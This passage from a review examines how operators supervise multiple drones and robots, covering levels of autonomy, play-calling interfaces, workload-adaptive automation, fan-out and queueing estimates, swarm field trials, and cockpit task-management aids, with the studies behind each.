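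Ernst and colleagues consider this most useful when no plan is clearly best, for instance when one is more likely to succeed and another is more likely to bring the drones back. The valley operator faces a similar choice between the plan with the fire map and the plan with the ridge and the relay. The operator would probably learn more from seeing both plans than from their scores of 16 and 19, which depend on values typed in before anyone knew what those values would rule out.

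The display still has to reduce each plan to a few numbers. In one illustration, a plan that meets 60% of the objectives at 80% risk has a 40% chance of success. Ernst and colleagues say that the first two figures combine to give the third, but they don't explain how the planner weighs them. A pilot who cares more about the target than about the drones might weigh them differently, and would need to look at both figures as well as the chance of success. Earlier simulator studies found that drone and airline pilots could spot problems accurately on displays of this type. The fighter version is still a design, and its designers haven't yet evaluated it with fighter pilots, so nobody knows whether a pilot under attack would have time to compare two plans.

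## How is work divided, and how many vehicles can one person supervise?

Planning software can send aircraft to different places, but someone must first decide which jobs the software will do and which the operator will do. One option is to set a level of autonomy before take-off and keep it for the whole mission. Another is to let the operator delegate during the mission by naming a manoeuvre and leaving the details to the machines. A third is to let the software move jobs between itself and the operator as workload changes. The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends heavily on this choice.

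### Four fixed levels compared

Rebensky and colleagues compared the manual, advice, consent and veto levels in their experiment with four simulated drones. Each of the 41 participants completed four five-minute missions, one at each level, in an order that varied between participants. The drones flew themselves along separate roads and photographed soldiers. Participants classified the soldiers or checked the software's labels, and also had to choose a road without enemies for a convoy.

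The researchers built mistakes into the software. On each mission it missed two targets and found 24. It mislabelled two of those 24 at every level except manual, where it did not suggest labels. Participants knew the software was right about nine times in ten. They could watch the camera feeds and take their own photographs if they thought a drone had missed someone.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
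|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload, from a standard questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong road, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice for accuracy, workload and stress. Advice hardly helped. People who received a suggestion still had to study the photograph, choose a label and confirm it, and some said this felt much like working manually.

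The gain in accuracy was real but small. Accuracy was five percentage points higher under consent than under manual, which is little more than one target on a mission with about 26. Working together, people and software were still more accurate than either would be alone. Software that finds 92% of targets and labels 92% of those correctly gets about 85% right by itself (0.92 × 0.92), almost the same as people achieved when they did all the labelling.

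Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these three measures, but Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent. Under veto, people corrected fewer of the software's wrong labels and spotted fewer of the targets it had missed. Some also disliked the role, and one complained of "not having any control and just reviewing". The choice of road is weaker evidence, because even the largest difference, four wrong choices against none, would occur by chance about one time in eight if the level made no difference.

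Five minutes also gives operators little time to become complacent, so veto might do worse on a long mission. The participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had never flown a drone. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of photographs were far from the average. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to operators who trust a machine much too little or much too much, and the choice of level may matter most for them.

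### Calling a play

The level of autonomy determines who makes a decision, but an operator with many vehicles also needs a quick way to give orders. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the Playbook approach, named after the book of moves that a sports team rehearses. A captain can start a complicated move by calling its name because every player already knows the parts.

In the valley, the operator might call a play named "search gully" and point to a gully on the map. The play is a template with blanks for the aircraft, the route, the height and the time to turn back. The operator can fill in any of these, such as by requiring the aircraft with the best heat camera, and the software fills in the rest. It then checks that the plan is feasible and carries it out. The operator can give just the play's name and the place when in a hurry, or specify every turn when there is time.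 The operator therefore sets the level of autonomy with each order.

In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a computer game in which each side's robots try to capture the other's flag. People did better when they could both call plays and steer robots individually than when they had only one of these options, though they also had to decide which to use, and their workload rose slightly. In a further experiment, flexible control helped people who supervised four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight.

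The US Air Force Research Laboratory later applied plays to military base defence in a simulation called IMPACT. One operator protects the base with uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water. To inspect something suspicious, the operator chooses a play and a location, and the software recommends a vehicle.

Plays work only for situations that somebody foresaw. If no play covers a walker stranded on a ledge above the fire, the operator has to build the manoeuvre step by step, probably at the busiest moment of the mission. The operator also needs to know exactly what each play does, because someone who wrongly believes that "search gully" includes a second pass will close the area too early.

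### Letting workload decide

Researchers call automation adaptable when the operator decides how much to hand over, as with plays, and adaptive when the software decides. With adaptive automation, the valley aircraft might normally ask for consent before marking a walker. When the operator becomes overloaded, it could switch to marking walkers unless the operator vetoes it, then switch back when the workload falls. The software could also return work to an operator who has too little to do, before their attention drifts.

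Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe an earlier test by Heard and colleagues of software that adapts to a supervisor's workload. People supervised a simulated aircraft by doing four jobs at workstations around a table, and had to walk between some of the workstations. The software estimated their workload from body sensors and chose a suitable level of autonomy or way of interacting with them. Their overall performance improved.

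Dividing work this way depends on an accurate workload estimate, and body sensors can confuse stress with work. Adams and colleagues later used the same algorithm on a person commanding a robot swarm in a demonstration for important visitors. As the demonstration began, the algorithm estimated the commander's physical workload at 61 out of 100, but the commander, who had just reported very high stress, rated it at 18. Software that relied on the higher figure might take tasks away from someone who was nervous but coping well.

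The estimates also rose and fell across the overload threshold within minutes. If software moved a job at every crossing, the operator would keep losing it and getting it back. A designer could prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the software could take a job when the estimate passes 60 and return it only after the estimate has stayed below 50 for a minute. Each transfer still takes attention, as search-robot users interviewed by Senaratne and colleagues found.

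Researchers know little about where to set such thresholds. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes STAR-SKY, a simulation for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines according to workload, fatigue, trust and other factors. So far, STAR-SKY has produced only initial pilot data.

### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise effectively. A common estimate uses only neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without the operator's attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it to restore acceptable performance.

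Suppose each aircraft in the valley can search by itself for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. When the operator finishes with the first aircraft, eight minutes remain before it needs help again. In that time the operator can attend to four others, at two minutes each. Counting the first aircraft, the fan-out is five:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5

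Now suppose the radio link is slow, and the operator has to wait two minutes for pictures before each interaction. If the operator can do nothing useful during the wait, each aircraft takes four minutes of their time instead of two. The fan-out falls to 8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1, or three. The calculation is the same if the operator spends those two minutes remembering what the aircraft was doing.

If each aircraft needs two minutes of attention in every ten, a fan-out of five leaves the operator no time for anything else. With four aircraft, the operator spends 24 of every 30 minutes on them and has six left for the map, the radio and the fire crews. Fan-out also depends on what performance the operator considers acceptable. An operator who doesn't mind an aircraft circling uselessly for a while has a longer neglect time, and so a higher fan-out, without supervising any better.

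### When several aircraft need help at once

The calculation treats requests as if they came on a timetable. In practice, two aircraft may need the operator at the same moment, and then none may need anything for five minutes. A simple queueing model gives an idea of the delay. It has one operator, who answers requests in the order they arrive. Requests come at random, at a steady average rate. Interactions last two minutes on average and vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before an interaction begins is:

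average wait = 2 minutes × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

An operator who is busy half the time keeps an aircraft waiting two minutes on average. At 80% the wait is eight minutes, and at 90% it is 18. Going from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth more work but more than doubles the wait, because the operator has so little free time to catch up.

This formula overestimates the delay for a small team because an aircraft that is already waiting can't make another request. The following figures allow for that, using the same two-minute interactions and neglect times that average eight minutes and vary in the same random way.

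| Aircraft | Operator busy | Average wait | Average number working without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 0.9 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 1.6 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 3.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 6.5 minutes | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 10.1 minutes | 4.0 |

Increasing the team from five aircraft to ten adds less than one working aircraft and quadruples the average wait for the operator. On average, no more than four aircraft can ever be working at once, because each needs two minutes of the operator's time for every eight minutes it searches independently. A ten-minute wait would also use up a third of an aircraft's useful flight time. Answering the most urgent request first would protect some aircraft from the worst delays, but it wouldn't give the operator any more time.

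*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan et al., 2026) made a similar estimate of how busy ten robots would keep one operator. Its robot arms learn a difficult task, such as putting a disk on a rod, partly by practising the easier reverse task, which also resets the scene for the next attempt. A person steps in only when a reset fails. During 1,365 seconds of practice with a test tube, an operator spent 42 seconds on such recoveries. Ten robots would therefore keep one operator busy 30.8% of the time (10 × 42 ÷ 1,365). The estimates for the other three tasks were 8.5%, 22.3% and 23.6%.

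Qiao and colleagues warn that although these averages suggest plenty of spare capacity, they don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait. They worked from measurements of one robot and never ran ten together. If a change in lighting disrupted all ten cameras, every robot could need help at once, and the last would wait while the supervisor helped the other nine. They suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only those that need help, although pausing suits a robot arm on a bench better than an aircraft in flight. They have not measured how much these steps would reduce peaks in demand.

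### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In November 2021, teams took swarms of robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base, for the programme's last field exercise. Adams and colleagues belonged to a team in which one person, the swarm commander, gave orders to a swarm of small drones, wheeled robots and simulated vehicles. They conclude that a single person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds.

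The commander never piloted a robot by hand. Inside a building with no view of the swarm, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and gave orders by calling plays, which the team called tactics. To inspect a building, for example, the process went as follows:

1. The commander selected the building and the tactic "Surveil".
2. Dispatching software chose nearby drones with the right cameras, unless the commander had named particular ones.
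3. Each drone planned its own route and avoided obstacles.
4. If a drone ran low on battery, another could take its place.

The team also wrote mission plans beforehand, each with several tactics that the commander could launch with one signal. On the day the visitors came, the opening plan used eight tactics to send out a swarm of 91 physical robots. Launching so many at once caused traffic jams over the launch area. The robots tried to resolve these themselves, and the commander could "nudge" any that stayed stuck.

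Every five seconds, the algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) were in that range, although Adams and colleagues give the share as 3.2%. This is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

That half hour of overload came in bursts. During the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day, 16.2% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken spell of overload in the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came a day later, when the communications network kept failing and hardly any robots were moving. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated, though comparisons with that shift are rough because the team had no speech recordings for it. The number of robots was not the only thing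 that made the job hard.

The commanders' own accounts suggest a better explanation, which is that supervising the swarm became difficult when the plays stopped working and the commander had to deal with robots one at a time. One felt "red lined" when the dispatching software couldn't be trusted to choose the vehicles because it had been mixing real and simulated robots. The commander had to pick out simulated ones individually, knowing that a mistake could send a real drone up near the safety crew. The same commander described "flying blind" when position reports arrived at least half a minute late. Both commanders found that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload.

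### How far the swarm result goes

Only two people served as commander during the measured shifts. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. A newly trained rescue worker would probably find the job harder.

The workload figures are also less exact than they look, because some of their inputs were not measured. Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a main source of the commander's workload, but the headset had no eye tracker. For the visual part, they used an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single large drone. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and they replaced the missing readings with random values in a realistic range. The estimates generally rose when the commander had more to do, which supports using them to compare one moment with another, but the exact share above 60 deserves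 less confidence.

Many of the estimates don't come from a swarm of 100. About a quarter come from shifts with 31 vehicles or fewer, and in another shift two commanders divided the town between them. On the visitors' day, 74 different physical robots set out in the first 35 minutes, and the count passed 100 only after the team added simulated robots.

The staged mission also left out some of the hardest work. Printed tags stood in for bombs, enemies and civilians, and a robot's software could look up what each tag meant, so the commander didn't have to decide whether a blurred shape was a person. That decision is most of the operator's job in the valley. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and told the commander what the team needed. Several drones fell out of the sky on one windy day, but the robots cost only about $750 to $3,900 each, so the team could accept losses that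 a team searching with four aircraft could not.

### Why earlier studies found lower limits

Rebensky and colleagues chose four drones for their experiment because earlier studies had found that performance can suffer once an operator has to monitor three or more. Such results seem to conflict with those for a swarm of 100 because researchers counted different things in the two kinds of study.

Fan-out helps to explain the difference. If a play controls 20 robots as one group, and each group can work for eight minutes before it needs two minutes of attention, the operator can supervise 100 robots by managing only five groups. This no longer works when robots in the same group need different decisions. In the valley, one aircraft may have found a warm shape while another is running out of battery, so grouping them saves the operator very little work.

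The studies also measured different outcomes. The earlier ones found that people missed more or performed worse as they supervised more vehicles. Adams and colleagues analysed workload but did not compare mission performance across swarm sizes. A commander can have a tolerable workload while several robots sit blocked or idle, so their results can't show that performance holds up as a swarm grows. The two sets of findings are compatible, because one trained person can keep about 100 robots in use if the software handles nearly everything, but may struggle with four drones whose pictures need human judgement. The ratios proposed for combat drones, from three to eight per fighter, are hard to interpret without knowing which of these jobs the pilot will have.

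### What ASSURE told the US regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, had to consider the same question for commercial drones. It funded project A26, which three universities in the ASSURE research alliance carried out. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) is the project's final report. Julie Adams is the first author of both this report and the swarm paper, so the two sources are not fully independent.

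The team first reviewed about 100 earlier publications. The studies covered groups of two to 20 vehicles, mostly in simulations without realistic flight, and relied heavily on people's own ratings. None was a field study of realistic missions. The team had planned trials with people but dropped them in September 2021 and did more computer modelling instead, so its results are predictions about a simulated supervisor.

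The team modelled two different jobs. In the first, a supervisor in a control room watches up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making a separate delivery, during the cruising part of the flight. In the second, a supervisor outdoors directs up to 11 drones in a controlled burn along a ridge. Some drop small spheres that start fires and others keep watch, so the drones have to coordinate.

In drone delivery, supervisors' workload rose with the number of drones and with how many took off together, but the length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference. How problems were handled mattered more. When a drone lost its link, workload rose only slightly if the supervisor could pass the drone to a specialist, and rose further if the supervisor had to deal with it while watching the others. Industry experts predicted that each drone would have an unexpected event about once a week,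 or about 14 a day in a fleet of 100, although they thought the drones would handle most of these themselves.

The ridge burn produced very high workload, often in the overload range, even with four drones. ASSURE describes the model as probably too pessimistic, since field experience suggested that the job was easier than the model predicted. The valley search is more like this job than parcel delivery, because its aircraft also share a goal and work around a fire.

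The number of drones was the main influence on workload, but the team had partly built that result into the model. It found no suitable data on people supervising more than about 10 to 15 drones, so it assumed that the effort of scanning them grows with their number, by a smaller amount for each extra drone. The simulated supervisor also did little real multitasking, and the team never modelled several unexpected events at once. Delays are likely to be worst when such events coincide, as the queue shows.

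ASSURE did not recommend a maximum number of drones. It concluded that one person could manage more drones, at a lower workload, if the drones were highly autonomous and could respond properly to unexpected events by themselves. It also said that the results must be checked with trained people and real aircraft, and that the FAA needed more answers before it could write substantial rules.

When ASSURE reported in 2022, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations barred one person from operating more than one small drone at a time. The FAA can waive that ban and has done so for companies that fly hundreds of drones in light shows. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight, including flights in which one person oversees several drones. A civilian search team planning to fly four aircraft with one operator would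 therefore need to check which rules now apply and whether it needs a waiver.

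## How can an operator be helped to attend to the right task?

When an operator supervises several aircraft, somebody has to decide which one needs attention first. Planning software can rank each aircraft's tasks, but it can't make a person look at the right screen. Even trained crews sometimes attend to the wrong task, and the best-documented cases come from crewed aircraft.

### Three crews

On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet broke off their approach to Miami because an indicator didn't show that the nose wheel had locked. They climbed to 2,000 feet, where all three of them and a fourth person in the cockpit became absorbed in the fault. The autopilot had disconnected, according to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, and nobody noticed that the aircraft was descending. It crashed in the Everglades. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had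 failed to monitor their flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) lists 99 deaths, and two survivors died later.

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had too many warnings. In November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts, each with its own list of actions. The alerts often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew could not plan the emergency landing, which succeeded, until they set the lists aside and asked which systems still worked.

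After an engine caught fire on American Airlines Flight 1400 in 2007, the pilots interrupted their checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. These interruptions delayed critical steps, including cutting off fuel to the burning engine, and the NTSB concluded that the delay contributed to further failures.

An aid for prioritising tasks has to do more than report faults, because one more alarm might have saved the Eastern crew but would only have given the Qantas crew one more item to deal with.

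### Cockpit task management

In 1991, Ken Funk of Oregon State University published a theory of what these crews were trying to do, which he called cockpit task management. As *The AgendaManager* (Funk and Braune, 1999) summarises it, a crew has to start, monitor and end tasks, and also rank them by importance, urgency and progress, so that it can attend to the highest-ranked ones and interrupt or resume the others.

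Pilots learn to prioritise tasks in this order: aviate, navigate, communicate, manage systems. They should turn to a lower task only while the higher ones are going well. The Eastern crew let a systems problem, a faulty indicator, distract them from flying the aircraft.

Funk's group sorted errors by whether a crew started a task wrongly, gave it the wrong priority or ended it wrongly. An operator in the valley could make all three by sending an aircraft to the footbridge too late, studying a warm rock while smoke closes the path, or continuing to search a gully that two aircraft have already covered.

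The group then searched past reports and found such errors in 76 of 324 accidents (23%) and 231 of 470 incidents (49%). An incident here is an event that endangered a flight without causing an accident.

Both percentages come from selected samples, so neither is a general error rate. For the accidents, the researchers read summaries from 1960 to 1989 and excluded those with obviously different causes, such as weather or mechanical failure. All 76 that remained contained at least one error. For the incidents, they chose engine emergencies, flights heading towards the ground, and approaches and landings. The share with errors was 19% in the first batch of engine emergencies but 54% in the reports of aircraft flying towards terrain. Crews also file incident reports voluntarily. Nobody counted how often crews make the same errors and land without trouble, so the figures show that these errors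 are common when flights go wrong, but not how much danger each error adds.

Automation doesn't necessarily reduce prioritisation errors. In a later comparison, Wilson and Funk found such errors in 28 of 210 incident reports from pilots of highly automated aircraft and in 15 of 210 from pilots of traditional ones. They concluded that task management may be harder in the more advanced aircraft. One plausible reason is that pilots must keep track of the automation as well as the aircraft.

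### What makes a task come first

Pilots in two simulator studies named 12 factors that affected how they ordered their tasks. The researchers considered three the most important: whether a procedure calls for the task, how much it matters to safety, and its salience, or how strongly the sights and sounds connected with it attract attention.

People's accounts of their priorities don't always match their behaviour. Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, describe a study by Colvin in which pilots said they considered a task's importance, the procedure and how far along the task was. Importance strongly affected their performance, but progress had only a limited effect. Iani and Wickens also cite evidence that people with several tasks of different lengths prefer to start with the longest. In the valley, an operator with that preference could keep three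 aircraft waiting for ten-second answers while redrawing the search map.

Salience helps operators when the most noticeable event is also the most important, but that is often a matter of luck. An operator can easily notice a warning light and miss something more important, such as a gradual descent at night.

Iani and Wickens tested the effect of a call from air traffic control on 40 pilots in a flight simulator. As each pilot approached an airport, a storm on the map changed direction towards the shorter of two approach paths. Half the pilots could learn this only from the map, while the other half also heard the call. Afterwards, 20% of those with only the map said they had noticed the change, compared with 60% of those who heard the call. The change influenced the choice of path for 25% of those with only the map and 55% of those who heard the call, a difference on the edge of statistical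 significance.

The researchers also varied the severity of the storm, but this made no significant difference to the pilots' choice of path. Pilots seem to have been influenced more by how noticeable the warning was than by how dangerous the weather was, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect of severity. The call didn't make pilots fly less accurately, so a designer can use salience to draw attention to a second task without necessarily harming the first, provided the software has chosen the right task.

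### Keeping track of the crew's goals

Funk and Braune's AgendaManager, which they built for a flight simulator, tries to make that choice from what the pilot intends to do. It works in five steps:

1. It identifies goals. The pilot repeats air traffic control's instructions aloud, and speech recognition software extracts the height, speed and heading. The AgendaManager also reads the goals set in the autopilot, and creates a goal for each fault that needs correcting.
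2. It checks whether each goal is being met, or at least whether there is satisfactory progress towards it.
3. It compares the goals with each other to find conflicts.
4. It ranks them.
5. It displays them as a list, with colours to indicate which need attention.

In Funk and Braune's example, air traffic control has told the pilot to slow to 240 knots, hold a heading of 070 degrees and descend to 9,000 feet. The pilot acknowledged the instructions but accidentally set the autopilot to 8,000 feet. The aircraft also has three faults.

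| Place in the list | Goal | Situation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Put out the fire in the left engine | Critical fault | Red |
| Middle | Slow to 240 knots | Too fast and not slowing | Amber |
| Middle | Descend to 9,000 feet | Conflicts with the autopilot's 8,000 | Amber |
| Middle | Hold heading 070 | On course | Grey |
| Lower | Restore hydraulic pressure | Too low | Amber |
| Bottom | Balance the fuel tanks | Pilot is transferring fuel and must stop later | White |

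When a fault is critical enough, the ranking departs from the order pilots learn, so the fire comes above the flying tasks. The heading appears in grey without comment so it doesn't distract the pilot from lines that need action.

A conventional alerting system would report the faults but not the wrong height, because it has no record of what the pilot intends. Funk, Cha and colleagues, in *Agenda Management*, cite a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which a conflict between the crew's intentions and the automation's settings killed 264 people. The crew were trying to land but had accidentally set the automatic flight system to climb away. In 1995, a crew approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an instruction to fly to one navigation point but set the flight computer for another. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159.

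### Does the AgendaManager help?

The test results come from eight airline pilots, after two others helped the researchers correct problems with the set-up. Each of the eight flew one 30-minute flight with the AgendaManager and one with a model of the conventional alerting system used in Boeing aircraft. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of system had no effect.

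| Average result | AgendaManager | Conventional system | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order when flying tasks competed with system faults | 72% | 46% | 0.03 |
| Time with every task going satisfactorily | 65% | 52% | 0.03 |
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Time to resolve a conflict | 34.7 seconds | 53.6 seconds | 0.08 |
| Time to correct a fault | 19.5 seconds | 19.6 seconds | 0.98 |
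| Pilots' rating, from −5 to 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.001 |

The AgendaManager helped pilots choose what to do, but it made almost no difference to how long they took to correct a fault. This was expected, because the procedure was the same with both systems. An earlier aid from the same group also helped. In a simulator test with 12 people, it cut prioritisation errors by 41% and the number of incomplete tasks by 82%.

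However, Oregon State University's *The AgendaManager* explains that the software also recorded all the performance data, including how correctly pilots ordered their tasks. The scores therefore probably reflect the same rules as the display, so they would favour pilots who could see it. This does no harm if the rules are right, but the test can't show that they are. Funk and Braune also acknowledge that the simulator was fairly crude and had one seat, whereas all the pilots normally flew with a colleague, and that the pilots' improvement between flights suggests they hadn't trained enough. The AgendaManager remained a research tool.

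### Guiding a drone supervisor's eyes

A supervisor of several drones must also judge whether the automation can deal with each event alone. A serious event that the automation can handle may need less attention than a milder one that it can't.

Cook, Smallman and colleagues (2012), in *Guided Attention For Autonomous System Supervision*, built this into an experiment. People monitored several simulated drone missions at once and decided when to intervene. The events varied in severity and in whether they were within the automation's scope. The researchers compared four displays:

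- events in a box separate from the map
- events on the map
- events on the map, sorted into categories by priority
- events on the map, sorted into categories that the supervisor could tailor to the task.

People were fastest and most accurate with the two displays that sorted events. Tailoring the display made monitoring even faster, but configuring it correctly took significant time, which reduced the advantage.

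Tailoring the display is worthwhile only if enough events follow. If it takes an operator 60 seconds and saves three seconds per event, it takes 20 events to recover the time. A valley operator who expects only eight events before the aircraft return would do better with fixed categories. The operator has more time to configure the display before take-off, but those settings may be wrong once the fire moves.

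Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, avoided this drawback by using software to track where the commander looked. In their study, 25 students, most of whom had military training, commanded a simulated mission in which three drones protected a convoy. The display added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if an eye tracker found that a student hadn't looked at a critical change within three seconds.

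Students scored higher on average with the cues, but only those who did the mission without cues first improved. Those who started with the cues did about equally well both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues helped most once people knew the task. Practice could also produce this pattern if the cues helped everyone equally, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. For example, if the cues and practice each add five points, students who start without cues improve by ten on the second mission. Those who start with cues gain five from practice but lose the five from the cues, so their score stays the same.

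It is also unclear how the cues worked, since 88% of the students said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues think people may have used the information without being aware of it, but say this needs more research. The cues didn't significantly shorten the time to the first decision after an interruption.

### A task list for the operator and the software

IMPACT, the base-defence simulation in which an operator directs vehicles by calling plays, includes a task manager for organising the whole job. It lists the operator's tasks and the software's tasks separately and shows which have started. The operator can hand a task to the software, take one back or add a new one. When the operator starts a task, the task manager links to the relevant parts of the display and sometimes sets them up in advance.

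The software also looks for new tasks in the team's chat messages. In the valley, if the fire crews' leader reported smoke at the footbridge, "check the bridge" might appear on the operator's list. The designers expected the software to misread some messages, so they kept the chat visible for the operator to compare with the list.

A working agreement is a set of rules for which tasks the software may take on, and under what conditions. A search operator might let the software send home any aircraft that is low on battery but leave every possible sighting of a walker to a person. The operator could also select one of the software's tasks to see the information needed to take it over.

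When the designers described the manager in 2016, they were still working out how to rank tasks. By default, it handled tasks in the order they arrived, so the bridge would come after three routine checks. This made it mainly a memory aid. The designers expected operators to forget fewer tasks, recover better from interruptions and be clearer about who was responsible for what, but they presented these as predictions to test because they had no experimental results yet.

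### NASA's wildfire assistant

NASA has tested an assistant on a mission much like the valley search. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the firebreaks around it. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one mission of each pair, a drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the other, worsening weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

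The assistant displayed a number from 0 to 100 for the risk that the mission would cause an injury, lose a drone, run late or overload the pilot. It reported each change in a chat window, where the pilot could type "why" for an explanation. When the risk reached 50, the assistant recommended a play, such as sending a drone back to base, and preselected it so the pilot only had to carry it out.

| Result | With assistant | Without assistant |
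|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Situation awareness rating (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the weather, among those who acted | 34 seconds | 67 seconds |

The ratings of workload, awareness and trust didn't differ significantly, and Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in performance either. But the numbers of pilots who acted suggest that the assistant helped. Eight pilots dealt with the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none did so only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 128 experiments (2 × ½⁸). The evidence for the weather is much weaker, with an equivalent figure of one in 16.

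Pilots' SART awareness ratings were almost identical with and without the assistant, even though most pilots missed the battery fault when they were alone. SART ratings don't reflect problems that people never noticed. In a separate question, pilots agreed more strongly that the station with the assistant gave them enough awareness to handle unplanned events.

The experiment gives little evidence about mission risk itself, because the researchers scripted the risk values in advance and showed them only to pilots with the assistant. They did not test whether software could calculate the risk correctly during a real fire. Workload was also low in every condition, so the missions may have been too easy for any aid to reduce it.

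### Where robot supervisors look

Eight of ten pilots missed a failing battery, possibly because a battery drains without any visible activity. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studied what draws the gaze of people watching two robots. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video of robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway, while an eye tracker logged each time their gaze moved from one robot to the other.

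The researchers divided each activity's share of these gaze shifts by its share of the session time. If a robot grips objects for 10% of the session but attracts 20% of the shifts while doing so, gripping scores 2. A score above 1 means an activity attracts more than its share of attention.

Precise work with the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. Six of the 12 participants ranked the robot's behaviour first among the things that had drawn their gaze, and four ranked visual features of the scene first. One participant reported being bored while a robot was stuck and interested again when it seemed to discover something.

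A stuck robot, though, is often the one that needs help. In the valley, an aircraft circling while it waits for a decision looks much less interesting than one descending towards a warm shape. If operators follow the same pattern, a display should make waiting and inactivity more noticeable.

People also differed in which actions attracted their attention. They agreed fairly well when they watched the same scenario, but much less across scenarios. Zhou and colleagues want to use such patterns to adapt robots' behaviour to individual operators, but haven't yet tried it. Their results are exploratory. Each participant saw a different pair of videos, had to talk to the robots while watching, and wasn't responsible for what happened to them.

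### When the aid is wrong

All of these aids depend on software identifying what matters. In the AgendaManager test, the speech recognition software failed to recognise between 5% and 10% of the pilots' goals. The experimenter entered those by hand, so the eight pilots never had to cope with a missing goal.

On a real flight, the software would eventually fail to recognise a goal, probably soon. If each goal has a 5% chance of going unrecognised and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 goals is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each goal has a 10% chance, it is 88%. Speech recognition has improved a lot, but a search operator doesn't say most goals aloud, so the software would have to infer them from less direct evidence.

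A missing goal is dangerous because nothing appears on the display. Suppose the pilot agrees to descend to 9,000 feet but sets the autopilot to 8,000, and the software never records the agreed altitude. The list shows no conflict, and a pilot who has learned to trust it may take that as confirmation that the setting is correct. If the software instead misrecognises "9,000" as "5,000", it reports a conflict even when the pilot has set the autopilot correctly. That error is easier to catch, but it takes attention from other tasks.

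Wrong rankings can be harder to spot because every line on the list may be true. If the valley software treats protecting the aircraft as the operator's main goal, it will put four battery reminders above smoke at the bridge. The operator could correct this quickly if the display also showed the goal behind the ranking. Otherwise, the operator would have to notice that the fifth item should be first, which is the judgement the aid is meant to support.

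Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, object more generally that using automation to monitor other automation gives the user yet another system to monitor. Checking an aid's suggestions can also take as much effort as the aid saves. Zhou and colleagues had AI suggest reasons for participants' gaze shifts. One participant found that the suggestions saved time but increased mental effort, and said the AI would have to be 80% or 90% accurate before they preferred it to doing the work themselves.

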